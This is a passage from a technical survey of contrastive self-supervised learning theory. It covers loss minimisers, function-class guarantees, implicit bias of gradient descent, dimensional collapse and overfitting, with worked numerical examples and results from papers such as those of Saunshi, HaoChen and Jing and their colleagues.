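The loss is still only slightly higher than the simplex's. Suppose the cosines follow a bell curve with the same average as in the simplex and a standard deviation of 0.083. With very many negatives, the loss is about 0.003 higher at τ = 1 and 0.014 higher at τ = 0.5. The excess peaks at about 0.09 near τ = 0.16, where separating the classes lowers the loss by 5.8 in total. Linear classification need not become less accurate, because if each class's weights are its own unit vector, the correct class scores 1 and every other class scores less.

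Treating each of ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs as its own class barely changes the Welch bound, which never exceeds 1/√d, or 0.088 in 128 dimensions. Close neighbours matter more at low temperatures, but they would not be very close even if the photographs had random directions. A typical photograph's nearest neighbour would then have a cosine of about 0.4 with it, and the closest pair in the collection would have a cosine of about 0.57.

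Dimensions can be a stricter limit when the ideal is the density ratio, since the inner product must then reproduce the whole dependence between anchor and positive. Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that a pair of encoders like CLIP's can approximate any joint distribution of two kinds of data, under mild conditions, if training can adjust the temperature and the dimension can grow. They also give an example in which the dimension matters. The inputs x and y are numbers between −1 and 1, and the logarithm of the density ratio is, up to a constant,

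cos(π(x − y)) + cos(2π(x − y)).

The unit vector (cos πx, sin πx, cos 2πx, sin 2πx)/√2 and its counterpart for y reproduce this function exactly at τ = ½. With three or fewer dimensions, some error remains whatever the encoders and temperature.

### Minimisers of the sigmoid loss

Current systems have far more inputs than dimensions. SigLIP 2, a Google model that matches images with text, uses about a thousand dimensions and ten billion image-caption pairs. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, found the minimisers for this case. The sigmoid loss judges each combination of image and caption separately:

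Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−βsᵢᵢ + b)) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ log(1 + exp(βsᵢⱼ − b)).

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine between image i and caption j, β is the inverse temperature and b is a bias. Training adjusts β and b along with the encoders.

The loss can approach zero if every matching pair is more similar than every mismatched pair. There is then a threshold r and a margin m > 0 such that sᵢᵢ ≥ r + m for all matching pairs and sᵢⱼ ≤ r − m for all mismatched pairs. Setting b = βr makes each term at most log(1 + exp(−βm)), which approaches zero as β grows. With 1,000 matching pairs and a margin of 0.1, the loss has a million terms, which at β = 300 sum to at most about 10⁻⁷. For InfoNCE with an adjustable temperature, Bangachev and colleagues find a similar condition, except that each anchor can have its own threshold.

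Many arrangements meet this condition, and the number of pairs that fit can grow exponentially with the dimension. For example, if each image shares a random direction with its caption, 1.2 million pairs in 128 dimensions have a margin of about 0.2. The result assumes that no two images have the same caption. If two images did, a matching and a mismatched pair would have the same cosine, and the margin would be zero.

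An image and its caption don't have to share a vector, either. In tests of eight SigLIP models on ImageNet, a flat boundary perfectly separated the image vectors from the text vectors. Bangachev and colleagues prove that such a boundary exists in every zero-loss arrangement with more pairs than dimensions if r lies between −m and m. Distance between positives therefore doesn't always mean that a network has fallen short of the ideal. The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, which requires positives to coincide, assumes a fixed temperature.

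### Small networks that reach the optimum

These results assume that training can place every vector freely, but a real encoder has to compute the vectors from the inputs. A very small network can do this for simple augmentations. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) studies a convolutional network with one layer of small filters. The network slides the filters across an image, squares their outputs, averages each filter's squared outputs over the whole image and applies a linear map. The proofs use a loss that equals InfoNCE, up to a constant, when the batch is infinitely large and the vectors have a Gaussian distribution.

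In the simplest case, the augmentations shift the image with wrap-around at the edges, change its brightness and contrast, and blur it by removing all detail above a cut-off frequency. Wave-shaped filters measure the image's power at different spatial frequencies, which shifting does not change. Changing the brightness affects only frequency zero, which the network can ignore, and scaling the output to unit length cancels changes in contrast. The blur leaves frequencies below the cut-off unchanged. All augmented copies of an image therefore get the same vector.

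The network also divides the power at each frequency by its average over the dataset. After this step, called whitening, a coarse pattern with an average power of 100 and a finer one with an average power of 4 vary equally. Equal variation in all directions minimises the part of the loss that spreads images apart. The network therefore reaches the global minimum, with zero approximation error. The proof assumes large images whose statistics are the same at every position, so it covers random noise as well as photographs.

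A representation with zero approximation error may not be useful. Any set of frequencies below the cut-off is optimal, and Torralba and Weiss see no reason to expect an arbitrary set to help with recognition. When they add noise to the shifted copies, the network can no longer reach the ideal, because it would have to remove the noise perfectly to give all copies the same vector. The best weights then depend on the dataset and concentrate on mid-range frequencies, because whitening favours frequencies with low power and robustness to noise favours those with high power.

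In experiments, networks trained with most simple augmentations did learn wave-shaped filters. These filters improved recognition on CIFAR-10 considerably over random weights, but linearly whitening the pixels, without gradient descent, did about as well for most augmentations. The augmentations used in leading systems produced more localised filters, which gave a larger improvement but which the theory does not explain.

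Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can also compute the required functions in some settings. In *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI*, Oko, Lin and colleagues (2025) study data in which a hierarchy of hidden variables generates both an image and its caption. They show that a transformer can approximate these functions efficiently by imitating belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities up and down the hierarchy. They also prove that near-minimisers of the contrastive loss are approximately sufficient, meaning they keep nearly all the information an image carries about its caption.

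### A linear map with a higher loss and better accuracy

In the toy model of Saunshi and colleagues, the less expressive encoder gives the better representation. Each input is a string of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and its label is the sign of a weighted sum of the first ten. Augmentations leave those ten unchanged and multiply the other 40 by random factors between 0 and 1, so they alter only what is irrelevant to the label, as changing an image's colours does when the task is to recognise animals.

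| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Useful minimiser | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious minimiser | 4.939 | 50% |
| Multilayer network, Adam | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Multilayer network, Adam with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear map | 5.134 | 99.5% |

A useful and a useless representation can have the same loss. Any representation that depends only on the first ten numbers can be changed to apply the same function to the signs of ten other numbers instead. The random factors cannot change a sign, so both versions give all copies of a string the same vector. The vectors also have the same distribution in both versions, so the losses are equal, even though the second version contains no information about the label.

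A linear map can't extract signs, so if it copies one of the last 40 numbers, it also copies the random factor, which has a mean of ½ and a mean square of ⅓. The output then has a variance of ⅓, and averaging over the copies of a string leaves a variance of ¼. The other 1/12, a quarter of the total, is disagreement between copies and raises the loss. Copying one of the first ten numbers produces no such disagreement.

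The losses in the table also suggest why each encoder stayed above the minimum. If the vectors have unit length, τ = 0.5 as in the paper's image experiments, and each anchor has 1,022 negatives, which follows from a batch of 512 strings, then copying the first ten numbers gives a loss of 5.134. The linear map reached exactly this loss. The multilayer network had 20 output dimensions, and vectors spread evenly over 20 dimensions have a loss of 5.036. With unlimited dimensions, the loss would be 4.937, close to the minimum in the table. Nearly all of the multilayer network's excess loss of 0.100 therefore seems to come from its limited dimension. This does not explain its low accuracy, since the linear map used only ten dimensions' worth of information and was much more accurate.

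Weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised the multilayer network's accuracy by 15 points and barely changed its loss. However, Saunshi and colleagues chose the strength of the weight decay by downstream performance, so part of the gain may come from that selection.

### Shuffling the inputs

Saunshi and colleagues proved that useless minimisers exist whenever augmentations are disjoint. Suppose there are N equally likely inputs, half dogs and half cats, and we start from any representation, including an ideal one.

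The first step replaces the vectors of all copies of an input with their average. Convexity ensures that this does not raise the loss, as in the proof by Arora and colleagues.

The second step shuffles the vectors among the inputs. With disjoint augmentations, an input's positive is another copy of that input, and its negatives are copies of random inputs. The loss therefore depends on the set of N vectors but not on which input has which vector. For example, four photographs may lie at the corners of a square, with the dogs at 0 and 90 degrees and the cats at 180 and 270 degrees. A line through the centre separates the two classes. If the dog at 90 degrees and the cat at 180 degrees swap places, the loss stays the same, but every line through the centre now puts one dog and one cat on each side.

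```
     before              after

       dog                cat
        |                  |
  cat --o-- dog      dog --o-- dog
        |                  |
       cat                cat
```

The last step counts how many labellings a linear classifier can produce. With N = 1.2 million and d = 128, it can split the N vectors in at most about 2^1,900 ways, but there are nearly 2^1,200,000 ways to label half the inputs as dogs. Most labellings are therefore far from anything the classifier can produce. In general, some shuffle leaves every linear classifier with an error of at least

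½ − O(√(d log N / N)),

which is about 47% in this example. The same count shows that fewer than one in 2^6,000 shuffles allow an error below 45%, so almost all representations with this loss are useless for telling dogs from cats.

If vectors must have unit length, the first step fails, because averaging different unit vectors gives a shorter one. In that case, the proof reassigns the vectors of each photograph's copies as a set. When photographs A and B swap, each copy of A takes the vector of the copy of B with the same crop and colour change. This works if the augmentations are drawn from the same distribution for every photograph, as in SimCLR.

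When augmentations are disjoint, the theorem rules out any useful guarantee based only on the augmentations, the dimension and the value of the loss. It does not show that training finds a useless minimiser.

### The augmentation graph

One way around the problem is to assume that augmented copies of different inputs sometimes coincide. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen et al., 2021) describes the augmentations as a graph. Every possible copy is a node, and the link between two copies x and x′ has weight w(x, x′), the probability that they form a positive pair. A chain of similar copies can then connect two dog photographs that never form a pair directly.

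Their spectral contrastive loss is

−2 E f(x)·f(x⁺) + E (f(x)·f(x⁻))².

Up to a constant, this is the squared error in approximating the matrix whose entries are w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)) by inner products of d-dimensional vectors, where w(x) is the total probability of x. The ideal minimiser uses the d leading eigenvectors of this matrix. Spectral clustering, a standard method for finding groups of nodes with few links between the groups, uses the same eigenvectors.

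Let λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ … be one minus the eigenvalues of the matrix. The number of small λs shows how many nearly separate pieces the graph has. As Saunshi and colleagues restate it, the guarantee bounds the classification error, up to constants, by

α/λⱼ₊₁ + jΔ/(λ_{d+1} − λⱼ)²

for any j up to d. Here α is the error in predicting an input's label from one of its copies, and Δ is the excess spectral loss over the ideal minimiser. If the augmentations are disjoint, each photograph forms its own piece, so the first N of the λs are zero. The bound is then infinite for any d below N. This agrees with the shuffling argument, because the N leading eigenvalues are tied and the loss does not determine which d directions the representation uses.

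Slight overlap does not help much. If a classifier can tell which photograph a copy came from with error rate e, then λ_{d+1} is at most 2e/(1 − d/N). To estimate e, Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, for each CIFAR-10 class to identify which of the class's 5,000 training photographs a copy came from. Average accuracy on new copies across the ten classes was more than 99.5%. With e = 0.005 and d far below N, λ_{d+1} is at most about 0.01, so the bound multiplies the excess loss Δ by at least 10,000.

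This test may overstate how disjoint the augmentations are. It distinguishes only 5,000 photos, but the population contains every photo that could have been taken, so an augmented photo of one dog may coincide with an augmented photo of a dog outside the dataset. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that overlap alone explains the success of contrastive learning.

### Identifying pixels and other tests

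Saunshi and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with two architectures that build in fewer assumptions about images, a vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations, all three showed a similar relation between contrastive loss and accuracy on CIFAR-10. The differences between architectures grew when the researchers removed cropping and then flipping.

They then made the augmentations disjoint. In every copy, they replaced 16 pixels with a 128-bit code computed from the source photograph. An encoder could then match positives by copying the code and ignoring the rest of the picture. ViT and MLP-Mixer reached a much lower contrastive loss than ResNet-18, but their classification accuracy was close to chance. ResNet-18 kept a higher loss and still classified well.

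A plausible explanation for the difference is that ResNet-18 applies the same small filters everywhere and then averages over positions, which makes it hard to read exact values at particular pixels. The network's approximation error, perhaps together with its training, kept it away from a minimiser that would have been useless for classification. Poor generalisation does not explain the difference, because Saunshi and colleagues measured both loss and accuracy on unseen images.

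They found a similar pattern with news articles on four topics. The simplest encoder, which averages learned word vectors and ignores word order, classified about 90% of articles correctly, despite a somewhat higher contrastive loss than the more expressive models. When the augmentation deleted 30% of the words at random, a transformer reached a very low loss but failed at classification. In a two-dimensional version, the transformer gave copies of the same article almost identical vectors, but it distributed the vectors of different topics in the same way, so the vectors did not separate the topics.

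Overlap does not explain every result. When the positives were halves of an article, both the transformer and a GRU, an older network that reads words in order, classified poorly. Both did well after Saunshi and colleagues added the full article as a third possible copy, even though this reduces the chance that copies of different articles coincide. Reducing the dimension can also help. With halves as positives, the GRU did poorly at 128 dimensions, but at two dimensions it did almost as well as the word-averaging encoder.

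### Guarantees that depend on the function class

To explain why the linear map works, a guarantee has to take the function class into account. Saunshi and colleagues proved one for encoders that apply a learned linear map to fixed features, such as the raw numbers in a string. It bounds the classification error by

4(2δ + √ρ)/λⱼ₊₁ + 2jΔ/((1 − λⱼ)(λ_{d+1} − λⱼ)²).

Each λ now measures the fraction of a feature combination's variance that comes from disagreement between copies of the same input. The terms δ and ρ depend on a labelling of the copies, which we can choose to make the bound as small as possible. δ is how often this labelling differs from the true label of the source, and ρ is the squared error of the best linear prediction of the labelling from the features.

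Most importantly, Δ is now the excess spectral loss over the best function in the class, f₁, instead of the ideal minimiser f₀. The approximation error in the contrastive loss no longer appears in the bound, which depends instead on whether the features can express the label.

In the string example, λ is 0 for the ten relevant numbers and ¼ for the other 40. If the label is the first number, the features express it exactly, so the first term of the bound is zero. With j = 10, the bound becomes 320Δ, so the best linear map classifies perfectly when Δ = 0. The guarantee is weak for encoders with a slightly larger Δ, because guaranteeing an error below 10% requires Δ to be below about 0.0003. The bound applies to the spectral loss, whereas the losses in the table are logistic.

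HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, extended the idea to nonlinear encoders. Suppose the augmentation graph has thousands of separate pieces but the encoder can distinguish only ten large groups of them. The paper calls such groups minimal implementable clusters. The function class can separate them from each other but cannot split them further. The loss is the average squared distance between positives, plus a penalty that keeps the outputs uncorrelated and equal in variance.

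Let α now be the probability that a positive pair falls into two different clusters. Within a cluster, take any output the encoder can produce and divide its average squared difference between positives by that between random pairs. Let γ be the smallest value of this ratio. If γ is large, no function in the class can split a cluster without also separating many positives. When the label is constant within each cluster and d equals the number of clusters, a linear map from the representation predicts the label with a squared error of at most

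(α/γ) · P_max/(P_min − α),

where P_max and P_min are the probabilities of the largest and smallest clusters. With ten equally likely clusters, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the bound is 0.022.

A more general version of the theorem counts independent functions instead of clusters. HaoChen and Ma apply it to strings like those of Saunshi and colleagues, and to a variant in which the relevant numbers form a block at an unknown position. With 50 numbers, ten of them relevant, the results are:

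| Restricted encoder | Dimensions needed | Larger function class | Dimensions at which it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | Unrestricted | Up to 2⁴⁹ |
| One ReLU layer | 1,024 | Unrestricted | Up to 2⁴⁰ |
| Convolutional | 1,024 | One fully connected ReLU layer | Below 25,600 |

"Can fail" means at least one minimiser in the larger class has a large squared error under every linear classifier. The linear encoder needs only ten dimensions because it handles only labels that equal one of the ten relevant numbers, while the other two restricted encoders can handle any label that depends on those numbers.

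The main weakness of these theorems is that d must match the number of functions exactly. With more dimensions, the minimiser may include the wrong features and omit some of the right ones. HaoChen and Ma leave this case open, although engineers rarely know the right number in advance.

They also trained real architectures on CIFAR-10 to produce m uncorrelated outputs of equal variance, and measured the average squared distance between positives, scaled so that m does not affect it directly. With ten outputs, the distance ranged from 0.053 for ResNet-101 to 0.131 for ResNet-18. With 300, it ranged from 0.340 for a Wide ResNet to 0.521 for ResNet-18. They conclude that the networks can divide the images into ten groups but not into 300 well-separated ones.

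Some increase is inevitable, because even an unrestricted encoder uses its best directions first. But if augmentations are as nearly disjoint as the source-identification test suggests, an unrestricted encoder could keep the distance below about 0.02 with 300 outputs. The measured values are much larger, which suggests that the networks themselves are limited. Part of this limit may come from their training rather than their architecture.

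### When a lower loss is worth having

Approximation error is a problem when the task needs the same information that would lower the loss. Retrieval is the clearest case. If the positive pairs are images and their captions, and the task is to find the right caption for an image, training and testing use the same relation, so the retrieval guarantee of Li and colleagues applies. The guarantee does not hold for an architecture that cannot reach a low loss.

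Systems that handle three kinds of data, such as images, text and sound, often score a triple by adding the similarities of its three pairs. In an example from Stuart and Wolf, each of three signals is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and their product is always +1. Any two signals are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. A sum of pairwise scores cannot represent this relation, however large the encoders are. Stuart and Wolf solve the problem by multiplying the encoders' three output vectors entry by entry and summing the results with learned weights.

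The linear map in the string example would fail if the label were the product of the first two numbers, because no linear classifier could recover that product from a copy of the first ten numbers. The encoder would need a nonlinear step, such as the ReLU layer that HaoChen and Ma analysed. A restriction therefore helps only if it removes functions that match positives by irrelevant details and keeps those that the task requires.

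Standard architectures may not be restrictive enough on their own to rule out useless representations with a low contrastive loss. In another test with SimCLR's full augmentations, Saunshi and colleagues subtracted the average vector of each class from a ResNet-18's output before computing the loss. This removed much of the information that a linear classifier needs. The network still reached a low loss, but its accuracy was poor. The subtraction used the true labels, which an ordinary network would have to infer from the image. But ResNets can learn to classify CIFAR-10 accurately, so a slightly larger one could probably compute something close to this representation. If so, ordinary training must avoid such representations for some reason other than the limits of the architecture.

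## Which low-loss representation gradient descent selects

Ordinary training usually avoids representations that have a low contrastive loss but are useless, even when the architecture could probably express them. This must result from the path training takes from its initial weights, which depends on the architecture and the optimiser. Researchers call the resulting tendency to reach some low-loss solutions rather than others implicit bias.

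Two training runs can both reach the minimum loss and still learn different representations, so implicit bias is distinct from a failure to lower the loss. The bias also matters when losses differ only slightly. Suppose that a representation maps inputs to a circle and gives all copies of an input the same vector, with τ = 0.5 and very many negatives. Spreading the inputs evenly around the circle gives a loss 1.176 lower than putting them all at one point. Placing a quarter of them at each of four evenly spaced points gives a loss 1.132 lower. This clustered arrangement could show four classes clearly, even though its loss is only 0.044 higher than that of the even spread, which need not show any.

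### Minimisers that ignore the data

Calder and Lee (2025), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning through Variational Analysis and Neural Network Optimization Perspectives*, examined how little the SimCLR loss depends on the data. Suppose that f gives every augmented copy of an input the same vector. The anchor's similarity to its positive is then always 1. With very many negatives, the loss becomes, up to a constant,

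E log E′ exp((u·v − 1)/τ),

where E averages over u, E′ averages over v, and both are independent draws from the distribution of output vectors. The inputs no longer appear in the formula. Wang and Isola had shown that the uniform distribution on the sphere minimises this expression. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, some function can always spread them uniformly, however clustered they are.

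For example, suppose the inputs are numbers in four equally large clusters, and let F(x) be the fraction of inputs below x. F(x) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the clusters look like. Placing x at an angle of 360·F(x) degrees spreads the inputs evenly around a circle and gives each cluster its own quarter. Placing x at 1,440·F(x) degrees also spreads them evenly, but each cluster covers the whole circle once. Both representations minimise the loss, but in the second, all four clusters have the same distribution of vectors, so no classifier can tell them apart better than chance. This is a continuous version of Saunshi and colleagues' shuffling argument.

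Calder and Lee also proved that the gradient vanishes when an augmentation-invariant f places equal shares of the inputs at evenly spaced points. This holds for any number of points, even if the points do not match the clusters in the data. On a circle, the loss falls as the number of points grows and then levels off. At τ = 0.5, the loss for six points is within 0.002 of the loss for the uniform distribution. Lower temperatures require more points to get this close.

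### How a network mixes the gradients of similar inputs

Let zᵢ be the vector of the i-th input and gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to zᵢ. If training could move every vector freely, zᵢ would move in the direction −gᵢ regardless of the input's content, and nothing would keep the vectors of inputs from the same cluster together.

A network can move its vectors only by changing weights that all inputs share. Write w for the weights and Jᵢ for the matrix of derivatives of zᵢ with respect to them. With n inputs and very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rate

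dw/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ Jⱼᵀgⱼ.

By the chain rule, the i-th vector then moves at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = Jᵢ(dw/dt) = −(1/n) Σⱼ Kᵢⱼgⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = JᵢJⱼᵀ.

K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a weight change for one input also moves another input's vector. Each vector therefore moves partly in response to the gradients of other inputs, mostly those the network treats as similar.

For a very wide network with one hidden ReLU layer and fixed output weights, the kernel has a simple formula. If θ is the angle between two inputs in degrees, it equals

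(xᵢ·xⱼ)(½ − θ/360)

times the identity matrix. For inputs of length one, this factor is 0.50 when they coincide, 0.42 at 20 degrees, 0.17 at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. Even if the loss has lost all dependence on the data, the kernel brings the geometry of the inputs back into training.

Calder and Lee applied this to tight clusters with perpendicular centres. The kernel then links almost only inputs within the same cluster, and all of a cluster's vectors move at nearly the same velocity. This velocity is proportional to the cluster's share of the data, so training may miss small clusters. All else equal, a cluster with 1% of the inputs moves at a fiftieth of the speed of one with 50%.

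Adding the same vector to two others can also reduce the angle between them once the network scales them to unit length. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which are 16 degrees apart.

To test the prediction, Calder and Lee used two-dimensional data with four clusters, centred at −3, −1, 1 and 3 along the horizontal axis. They started with output vectors that were not clustered. When they trained a network, the four clusters appeared by iteration 15, and the arrangement settled after about 200 iterations. When they moved the vectors freely, without a network, the vectors spread out uniformly over 1,000 iterations without forming clusters. The iteration counts of the two runs are not directly comparable, because the kernel also changes the speed of training.

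The theorem only partly explains this result, since cluster centres on one line are not perpendicular. In the wide ReLU limit, the kernel is 1.5 between inputs at 1 and 3 but only 0.5 between two inputs at 1. Inputs at 1 should therefore respond more strongly to gradients from the cluster at 3 than to those from their own cluster, and the theorem does not explain why the two clusters separate.

The analysis also covers only networks with one hidden layer and data far simpler than photographs. It does not prove that the clusters last, but Calder and Lee conclude that they can remain visible for a substantial part of training even if the network eventually reaches a structureless minimiser.

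### Whether the initial kernel lasts

The kernel depends on the weights, so it can change as they do. If it barely changes, the architecture and the random initial weights determine which inputs move together throughout training. *When Can We Approximate Wide Contrastive Models with Neural Tangent Kernels* (Anil, Esser and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) studied how much the kernel changes in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer of M units. Most earlier work on the training dynamics of contrastive learning covered only linear networks.

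Which low-loss representation gradient descent selects depends on how the loss measures similarity. With cosines, as in SimCLR, the kernel changes by at most a constant times (log M)³/M^(1/6) during the first M^(1/6) steps. With unnormalised inner products, Anil and colleagues constructed an example in which the kernel grows without limit within a training time of log M, however wide the network is. Their example uses a loss that is linear in the similarities, so the network can keep lowering it by making its weights larger, which cosines prevent.

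The guarantee for cosines is weak at realistic widths. For a million hidden units, M^(1/6) is only ten steps, and (log M)³/M^(1/6) is about 264, which is a large change. But in experiments with three hidden layers, the change in the kernel shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√M, so the kernel may be much more stable than the theorem guarantees.

Anil and colleagues also examined a simplified loss for networks whose output weights must stay perpendicular. The best output weights are then the principal components of a matrix built from the hidden layer's features. In a wide network, this matrix stays close to its initial value, changing by at most order t/√M after t steps. On MNIST, a linear classifier was about as accurate on the principal components of the initial matrix as on the output of the fully trained network. This suggests the random initial features can largely determine the result,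 at least for this loss and simple data.

Initialisation can also waste a dimension, because two output units that start with identical weights compute the same number throughout training. Random initial weights make this practically impossible. None of these theorems covers training until convergence, which matters because small early differences can grow.

### Training on two nearly equal losses

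Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, tested whether small differences in the loss lead training to different representations. They compared the ordinary contrastive loss with a version that uses labels to exclude negatives that share the anchor's class. The two losses become nearly equal as the number of classes grows. In each comparison, both ResNet-50 networks started from the same weights and trained on the same batches with the same augmentations.

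To compare two networks, they computed the cosines between all pairs of inputs in each representation and measured how well the two sets of cosines agreed, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). A CKA of 1 means that the two sets match after centring, except for scale. On Tiny-ImageNet, the CKA was 0.87 after 1,000 epochs. The CKA between the ordinary contrastive network and one trained with supervised contrastive learning, which also pulls all images of a class together, was only 0.043.

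The two networks' weights diverged during training. On CIFAR-100, their total weight changes over 1,000 epochs were 85.7 degrees apart, almost perpendicular. For 100 images of one class, the average changes in their output vectors were 27.8 degrees apart. Luthra and colleagues measured this smaller angle after reducing the vectors to three dimensions, which may have hidden some differences. Still, together with the high CKA, it suggests that training can reach similar representations through very different weights.

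Similar representations can still differ in usefulness, as the accuracies in linear evaluation show:

| Dataset | Ordinary contrastive loss | Same-class negatives removed | Supervised contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.7% | 68.4% | 69.5% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 65.3% | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 44.6% | 45.8% | 48.7% |

On Mini-ImageNet, removing the same-class negatives raised accuracy by 7.3 points. The supervised contrastive network had a low CKA but was the most accurate of the three on every dataset, so a low CKA does not indicate a poor representation.

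Luthra and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the two tables of cosines can drift apart. It predicts closer agreement with more classes and higher temperatures, and the experiments confirmed both trends. As a numerical guarantee, the bound is almost empty. One of its factors is

Δ = 2e^(2/τ)(1/C + ε)/(1 − 1/C − ε),

where ε accounts for chance variation in the make-up of the batches. They put Δ at about 0.01 for 1,000 classes, a batch size of 512 and 99% confidence. With those values, ε is at least 0.10, so the formula gives at least 1.7 at τ = 1 and about 10⁸ at τ = 0.1. They acknowledge that another factor, which grows exponentially with training, soon makes the bound uninformative in large-scale training.

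The experiment shows that a small change to the loss need not lead to an unrelated representation, even though the two networks' weights move far apart. It holds all randomness fixed, so it does not show how similar two networks with different initial weights would be.

### Collapsed dimensions

Implicit bias can also make a representation worse. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs and found that its 128-dimensional output vectors for validation images hardly varied in several directions, which is known as dimensional collapse. This is surprising because the negatives push vectors apart, and the ideal minimiser would use every dimension.

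Whether using fewer dimensions counts as a failure to lower the loss depends on the temperature. With very many negatives, spreading vectors evenly over 64 dimensions instead of 128 raises the loss by only about 0.016 at τ = 0.5, but by about 0.38 at τ = 0.1. The increase at τ = 0.5 is so small that implicit bias can easily determine how many dimensions the network uses.

Jing and colleagues identified two mechanisms in linear networks. The first is strong augmentation, which can make copies of one input differ more along some direction than different inputs do. Using that direction would separate positives more than negatives, so training shrinks its weights exponentially, even though a downstream task might have needed the direction.

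The second mechanism requires no strong augmentation, only more than one layer. Suppose a direction has strength s in each of two layers, and the data encourage its growth at a rate λ. Each layer's gradient is multiplied by the strength of the other layer, so

ds/dt = λs³, compared with ds/dt = λs in a single layer.

If two directions both have λ = 1 and start with strengths of 0.1 and 0.05, the first stays twice as strong as the second in a single-layer network. With two layers, the first reaches 1.00 in each layer at time 49.5, when the second has reached only 0.058. A direction's strength in the whole network is the product of its strengths in the two layers, so the ratio between the directions has grown from 4 to about 300. As the strong direction separates the inputs, the gradient weakens, so the weak direction may never catch up.

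The projection head seems to protect the vectors that engineers use downstream. In linear evaluation on ImageNet, Jing and colleagues obtained these accuracies after 100 epochs:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SimCLR, two-layer nonlinear head | 66.5% |
| SimCLR, linear head | 61.1% |
| SimCLR, no head | 51.5% |
| DirectCLR, no head | 62.7% |

Without a head, the collapse occurred in the representation itself. DirectCLR, the method Jing and colleagues propose, applies the loss to only part of the representation. The remaining entries still carry information from earlier layers, which reaches them through a shortcut connection. DirectCLR beat the trained linear head, which supports the linear theory. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear head works better still.

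A follow-up, *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022), linked collapse in the projection head to the strength and number of augmentations. This agrees with the first mechanism.

### Features that training drops

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied a second kind of harm. They suspected that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions and therefore discards features that a later task may need. In their model, each input contains a class feature (such as dog or cat), a subclass feature (such as fluffy or not fluffy), one of several irrelevant features (such as a grass or forest background), and noise.

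Xue and colleagues first considered supervised contrastive learning. Every minimiser of the loss maps all training images of a class to one point, but some minimisers still separate fluffy from non-fluffy dogs on new images. To do so, a linear encoder must use the noise in each training image to cancel the subclass feature, fluffiness. New images have different noise, which no longer cancels it. The cancellation requires extra weights, and they proved that the minimiser with the smallest weights discards the subclass feature.

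Gradient descent can learn this feature and later lose it. Suppose that most animals in the data are fluffy. The average image of each class then contains fluffiness, and gradient descent first strengthens the dominant direction in these averages. Xue and colleagues proved that gradient descent learns the subclass early in training if the average fluffiness is large enough. In their simulations, it later unlearned the subclass as the members of each class merged.

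The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with labels for 20 broad classes. A linear classifier's accuracy on the 100 finer classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the broad classes never dropped. With the supervised loss alone, accuracy on the finer classes was 26.1%. Mixing in the unsupervised loss with a weight of 0.2 raised it to 41.4%.

Ordinary contrastive learning can lose the class feature instead. With d output dimensions, the smallest-weight minimiser keeps the d features that vary most, and the linear encoder's bias term can take up one of these places. In one simulation with three dimensions, the trained encoder dropped the class feature once the irrelevant feature's variance exceeded the class feature's variance of 0.64, although Xue and colleagues proved that another minimiser with the same training loss keeps the class feature.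 More dimensions help in this case, but not if every image has its own irrelevant feature that augmentations leave unchanged while they disturb the class feature.

To test this with real images, Xue and colleagues added one random bit to CIFAR-100 images as an extra channel, much as Saunshi and colleagues added identifying pixels. Accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 11.7% to 38.5% when network width increased from 4 to 128. Wider networks produce vectors with more dimensions but are also more powerful, so dimension may not explain the whole gain.

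The least supported part of this account is the claim that gradient descent is biased towards simple solutions. The theorems about dropped features concern the smallest-weight minimiser of a linear encoder. Researchers conjecture that gradient descent is biased towards this minimiser, but they still disagree about whether it favours small weights or low rank in problems of this kind. The CIFAR-100 experiment shows that a deep network can unlearn a feature, but it does not identify the cause.

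### Longer training and early stopping

*Understanding InfoNCE* (2025) derives the similarities at which the expected gradient of the loss is zero, and argues that reaching them typically takes many negatives or prolonged training. Longer training should bring a network closer to the minimum of its training loss, but the network can approach that minimum while moving away from the ideal minimiser.

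Rabin, Davis and colleagues observed this with SimCLR in *Overfitting In Contrastive Learning?* (2024). They trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes for up to 5,000 epochs, and the loss on validation images began to rise after epoch 500. The part of the loss that pushes negatives apart kept improving, but the part that pulls copies of the same image together got worse as those copies drifted apart. The network had learned to match copies only for its training images. The part that pulls copies together began to worsen before the total loss did, so Rabin and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to stop training. They did not measure classification accuracy, so it is unclear whether stopping then would give a better representation.

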